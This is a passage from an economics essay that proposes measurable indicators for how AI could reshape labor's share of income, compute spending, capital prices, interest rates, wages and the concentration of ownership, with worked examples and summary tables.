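Past data mostly suggest an elasticity below one. Trammell and Patel note that among countries with equally advanced technology, capital's share of income tends to be smaller where there is more capital per worker. Britain and France seemed to be exceptions in the twentieth century, when the ratio of capital to output fell along with capital's share of income. But the economist Matthew Rognlie found that the ratio and the share moved in opposite directions after he excluded housing and corrected for depreciation and the changing prices of capital goods.

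In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) estimate an elasticity of 0.54 from nine industries in twelve countries between 1998 and 2019. At that value, halving the price of capital relative to labor would reduce capital income by about 27 percent relative to labor income. They also simulate a 10 percent yearly fall in the price of computers, software and communications equipment. In the simulation, this equipment's share of income reaches zero within 30 years, and labor's share rises. The equipment's share reaches zero partly because their method subtracts a fixed amount from it each year, and the data come from before the AI boom. The researchers acknowledge that AI could raise the elasticity above one by changing how companies combine tasks.

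A falling labor share during a boom would not prove that the elasticity is above one. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56 percent larger than without AI and labor's share falls from 60 to 45 percent, even though tasks are gross complements. In a plain CES economy with an elasticity of 0.5, that much extra capital would raise labor's share to about 70 percent. Labor's share falls in the scenario because firms also move tasks from people to machines. Testing the elasticity therefore requires a separate measure of automation, or a period when capital grows but firms automate little.

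Comparing labor's share across industries is difficult because companies rent much of their AI. Suppose a hospital has $100 million of revenue, pays $60 million in wages and buys nothing from other firms. It then replaces $10 million of wages with AI. If it owns the AI equipment, labor's share of its income falls from 60 to 50 percent. If it rents the same service for $10 million, the payment counts as an operating cost and reduces the hospital's income to $90 million. Labor receives $50 million of that, or 56 percent, and the capital income from the AI is counted at the cloud company.

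This may be one reason AI seems to have spread so little. Bontadini and colleagues find that the share of US business income going to software capital has risen sharply since 2017, but mostly in the industries that produce software. When they count cloud payments as capital income of the firms that use the services, the rise in other industries is noticeably larger. Their adjustment includes ordinary cloud computing, so it doesn't isolate AI.

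### Spending on compute as its price falls

When the price of computing halves, its share of spending rises only if people buy more than twice as much, and for decades they did not. Trammell describes this as a pessimistic reading of Moore's law, in which the value of computation halves every 18 months because people run out of uses for it.

AI may be reversing this pattern. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that investment in data centers, computing hardware and networking rose from 0.7 to 1.4 percent of US GDP by early 2026. Since 2023, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year. Patel notes that an Nvidia H100 chip costs more to rent than it did three years ago, even though newer chips are much better. Patel's explanation is that smarter models can do more valuable work with the same hardware.

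The full-automation model predicts that compute's share of GDP will keep rising as AI takes on new kinds of work. The weak-links model allows a temporary rise, followed by a fall once computing is plentiful and something else limits output. The human-services model also predicts an eventual fall, because people run out of things they want from machines, but new uses can delay it for a long time. Trammell's essay for Forethought gives the example of oil, which was first used as lamp fuel and later to power cars and make plastics. Oil's share of GDP rose while production grew a thousandfold.

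The current rise is only weak evidence for full automation, because it reflects what investors expect as well as what users want. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that companies worldwide bought about $180 billion of AI chips in 2025, while sales of AI software and services came to only $72 billion. A chip shortage can also raise rents temporarily. Users' spending on AI after chip supply has caught up would be a better test.

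Economists also disagree about how fast the price is falling. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that the price of leading models, adjusted for their capabilities, fell by 38.5 percent a year between March 2023 and March 2026, with an error range of 14 to 56 percent. They divide the launch prices of new models by a capability score, whereas Epoch AI tracks the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance. If spending doubled in a year, the amount of AI bought would have grown 3.3-fold by the first measure and 26-fold by the second. Either increase would mean that demand responds strongly to price.

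The national accounts add another error. Epoch AI estimates that measured US GDP growth has been about 0.3 percentage points too low because the statistics miss most of the income Nvidia generates in the United States. Almost all of the missing income is profit, so one year of this error makes labor's share look about 0.2 points too high. By 2028, growth could be understated by 2 points.

### Capital goods and consumer goods

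If automation reaches machine production first, machines should become cheaper relative to consumer goods, which single-product models rule out. Their relative price would keep falling if consumers still wanted human services. It could level off if automation later spread to the production of consumer goods and people did not insist on human services.

Trammell reports that capital goods have become significantly cheaper relative to consumer goods in recent decades. *Structural Change in Production Networks and Economic Growth* (Gaggl, Gorry and vom Lehn, 2025) finds the same divergence within services. Services that help produce new capital have become relatively cheaper, while services for consumers have become more expensive. But labor's share fell over much of this period, so cheaper capital goods do not by themselves protect it.

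An average price can also hide a weak link. Suppose a data center costs $100 million, with $60 million for chips and $40 million for the building and power supply. Chips of the same quality become 30 percent cheaper each year, while everything else becomes 3 percent more expensive.

| Year | Chips | Building and power | Total | Change in total from the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $60 million | $40 million | $100 million | — |
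| 1 | $42 million | $41 million | $83 million | −17% |
| 5 | $10 million | $46 million | $56 million | −5% |

By year 5, the building and power supply account for more than four-fifths of the cost. If robots could do the construction, the total cost would keep falling quickly. The prices of buildings, transformers and power plants are therefore better indicators of full automation than chip prices, which have fallen for decades without making capital self-reproducing.

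Cheaper consumer goods could hide this progress, because the relative price of machines will not change if AI makes machines and consumer goods cheaper at the same rate. In *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, Highfill and Samuels (2026), two economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, find that industries that use AI more intensively charge lower prices, partly because their labor and materials costs are lower.

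### Interest rates as a signal

People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. People who expect AI to kill everyone have little reason to save either. In both cases, long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise before the event. In the standard model,

real interest rate = impatience + η × expected growth of consumption + yearly chance of extinction.

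With an η of 2, each extra percentage point of expected growth adds two points to the real interest rate. If investors became certain that consumption would grow by 10 percent a year instead of 2 percent, real rates would rise by 16 points.

In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from low 30- to 50-year real interest rates that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. They developed the argument in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). In a later version, they find that countries with faster actual and expected growth tend to have higher medium-term real rates. Earlier research, much of it on shorter-term rates, had found a weak or negative relationship.

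*Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, March 2026) discusses why interest rates did not yet reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations.

Yields on long-term US government bonds, including inflation-protected ones, have even fallen around major AI releases. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined 30 days between November 2022 and December 2025 on which leading laboratories released major models. The average drop in yields exceeded 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and lasted about six weeks. It was concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI to arrive sooner.

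In the standard model, the average AI release lowered either expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. Such an outcome could be human extinction or an economy so rich that money no longer matters. Investors may expect the gains from growth to go to someone else, since it would be strange for faster AI progress to make them expect slower growth.

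Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year, yet the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The extra return on shares over safe assets rises from 6 to more than 20 percent. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI can shift wealth toward households that own risky assets, while the households whose choices set the price of safe bonds expect to consume less. They also cite Ricardo Caballero's argument that wealthy owners may save much of their gains, increasing demand for safe assets. AI could also improve government finances and make public debt safer.

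A follow-up study by Daniel Björkegren found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight ones. This is consistent with investors expecting open models to spread the gains more widely, though other differences between the releases could also explain it.

Low safe interest rates fit both slow growth and fast growth that benefits few owners. The return on new capital helps distinguish them. If growth is slow, both the safe rate and the return on new capital should stay near current levels. If growth is fast and ownership is broad, both should rise. If growth is fast but the gains go to few owners, the return on capital should rise while safe rates stay low. But market power or greater fear of risk can also widen the gap between the two, and central banks and government borrowing affect bond yields for reasons unrelated to AI.

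### Wages in exposed and unexposed jobs

In Korinek and colleagues' 2030 scenarios, the wage gap between cognitive and other jobs widens as AI's impact grows. If robots then automate physical work, physical jobs should lose their wage advantage. Under the weak-links view, pay should rise in jobs where AI does only some of the tasks and fall in jobs where it does all of them.

Imas told Patel that any effect of AI on jobs is so far hard to find, even in the Yale Budget Lab's detailed analysis. Hiring of junior software developers may be slightly below its earlier trend, while demand for senior developers has, if anything, increased. Changes in how people work may show up before changes in pay. In an August 2026 survey by Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos, one in five US workers said AI now does work they used to give to a colleague or contractor.

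Average wages can rise because low-paid workers lose their jobs. Suppose a firm employs five junior developers at $60,000 and five senior ones at $120,000. If it lays off three juniors, its average salary rises from $90,000 to $103,000, although nobody gets a raise. Tracking the same people over time avoids mistaking this change for wage growth. Imas points out that telephone operators lost their jobs to automation between 1920 and 1940 and often ended up in lower-paid work. Unemployment figures would leave out most of that loss. Displaced workers can also lower wages in the jobs they move to, which makes the gap between exposed and unexposed jobs look smaller.

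Imas proposes testing the demand for human work by asking customers what they would pay for a fully automated service and for the same service with a person doing one task, such as explaining a diagnosis. The answers will be more reliable once the automated version is available and people are spending their own money. Tastes could still change as a new generation grows up with AI.

### Who owns the gains

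Profit margins along the AI supply chain show which companies have market power or a scarce asset. If Nvidia's margin falls as chip supply expands, much of its current profit came from a temporary shortage. If the profit then moves to cloud companies or AI laboratories, users have not gained. For the whole economy, Fortune (2026) reports that profit margins reached a record 14.9 percent of GDP in the second quarter of 2026. Neither measure shows how many people own the profitable companies.

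The difference between private and public investment returns is more informative about concentrated ownership than private companies' growing share of corporate capital, which shows only that more of it is closed to small investors. Even a modest difference in returns adds up, since a dollar grows to about $10 after 30 years at 8 percent but to about $4.30 at 5 percent. Trammell and Patel cite Thomas Piketty's finding that the largest US university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010, but that evidence predates the AI boom.

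Private returns are easy to overstate. If nine of ten startups fail and the tenth becomes worth 20 times its original price, an investor who put equal amounts into all ten doubles their money. A study that counted only the survivor would show a twentyfold gain. Private funds also report estimated values for assets they haven't sold, and their investments may be riskier than public shares. A fair comparison would include the failures and measure returns against what the same cash would have earned in public shares over the same period.

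Each wealth group's share of consumption would show whether owners spend their gains. If the richest households' share of wealth rises much faster than their share of consumption, they are reinvesting, which speeds up growth in a fully automated economy. If both rise together, the owners' spending could support human services. Today's estimates are too rough for this test. CitriniResearch's figure of 65 percent for the top fifth of earners is well above the 52 percent limit implied by household surveys, and neither is broken down by wealth. Mallaby and Patterson, in *K-Shaped Everything + Affordability Crisis + Trump vs. Mamdani Populism*, discuss why the divide between rich and poor is hard to measure.

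### Few owners or a low labor share

Concentrated ownership and a low labor share can occur separately. In the following two economies, the richest 1 percent receive 5 percent of all labor income.

| | Labor share | Richest 1 percent's share of capital income | Their share of all income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad ownership | 30% | 10% | 8.5% |
| Narrow ownership | 60% | 60% | 27% |

The economy with the much lower labor share is more equal, at least at the top. The most direct way to distinguish the two is to measure how capital income, including income from private companies and pensions, is divided among wealth groups. If labor's share fell but the richest group's share of capital income didn't change, automation or market power could be responsible, but ownership would not have become more concentrated. Ownership would be the problem if the richest group's share of capital income rose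 while labor's share held steady. In that case, differences between private and public returns would be an early warning, while wages in exposed jobs would be of little use as a signal.

### What could change by 2028

Prices, spending on compute, profit margins and wages could all change noticeably by 2028. A large fall in junior hiring or in the cost of building power plants would also be visible by then. Interest rates could move within days if investors changed their minds. These measurements could show that AI is having a large effect, but not whether people will always keep some essential tasks.

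The labor content of the supply chain could start to fall by 2028, but the most detailed US input-output tables appear only every five years. Showing that labor content approaches zero would probably take decades, as would testing whether people still want human services after machines have long been better and cheaper, or whether fortunes last for generations. In the slower version of Jones and Tonetti's model, even growth rates would not distinguish the three futures for about 75 years.

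In the table, a dash means that the position makes no clear prediction.

| Indicator | Full automation | Lasting weak links | Strong demand for human work | Few owners | Clear result by 2028? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor content of the AI supply chain | Falls toward zero | Stays above zero | — | — | No |
| Labor's share as capital grows | Keeps falling | Recovers if automation slows | Recovers once machine goods are plentiful | — | No |
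| Compute's share of GDP as its price falls | Keeps rising | Rises, then falls | Eventually falls | — | Direction only |
| Price of capital goods relative to consumer goods | Falls, then may level off | Decline slows | Keeps falling | — | Partly |
| Return on capital and safe interest rates | Both rise if ownership is broad | Both stay near current levels | Return on capital eventually falls | Return on capital rises, safe rates stay low | Possibly |
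| Wages in exposed jobs | Fall first, other jobs follow | Rise where AI does only some tasks | Rise where customers want a person | — | Yes, for office work |
| Profit margins in the AI chain | — | — | — | High margins are possible but not proof | Yes |
| Private returns minus public returns | — | — | — | Gap persists or widens | Partly |
| Richest households' share of consumption | — | — | Rises if owners buy human services | Rises more slowly than their wealth if they reinvest | Partly |
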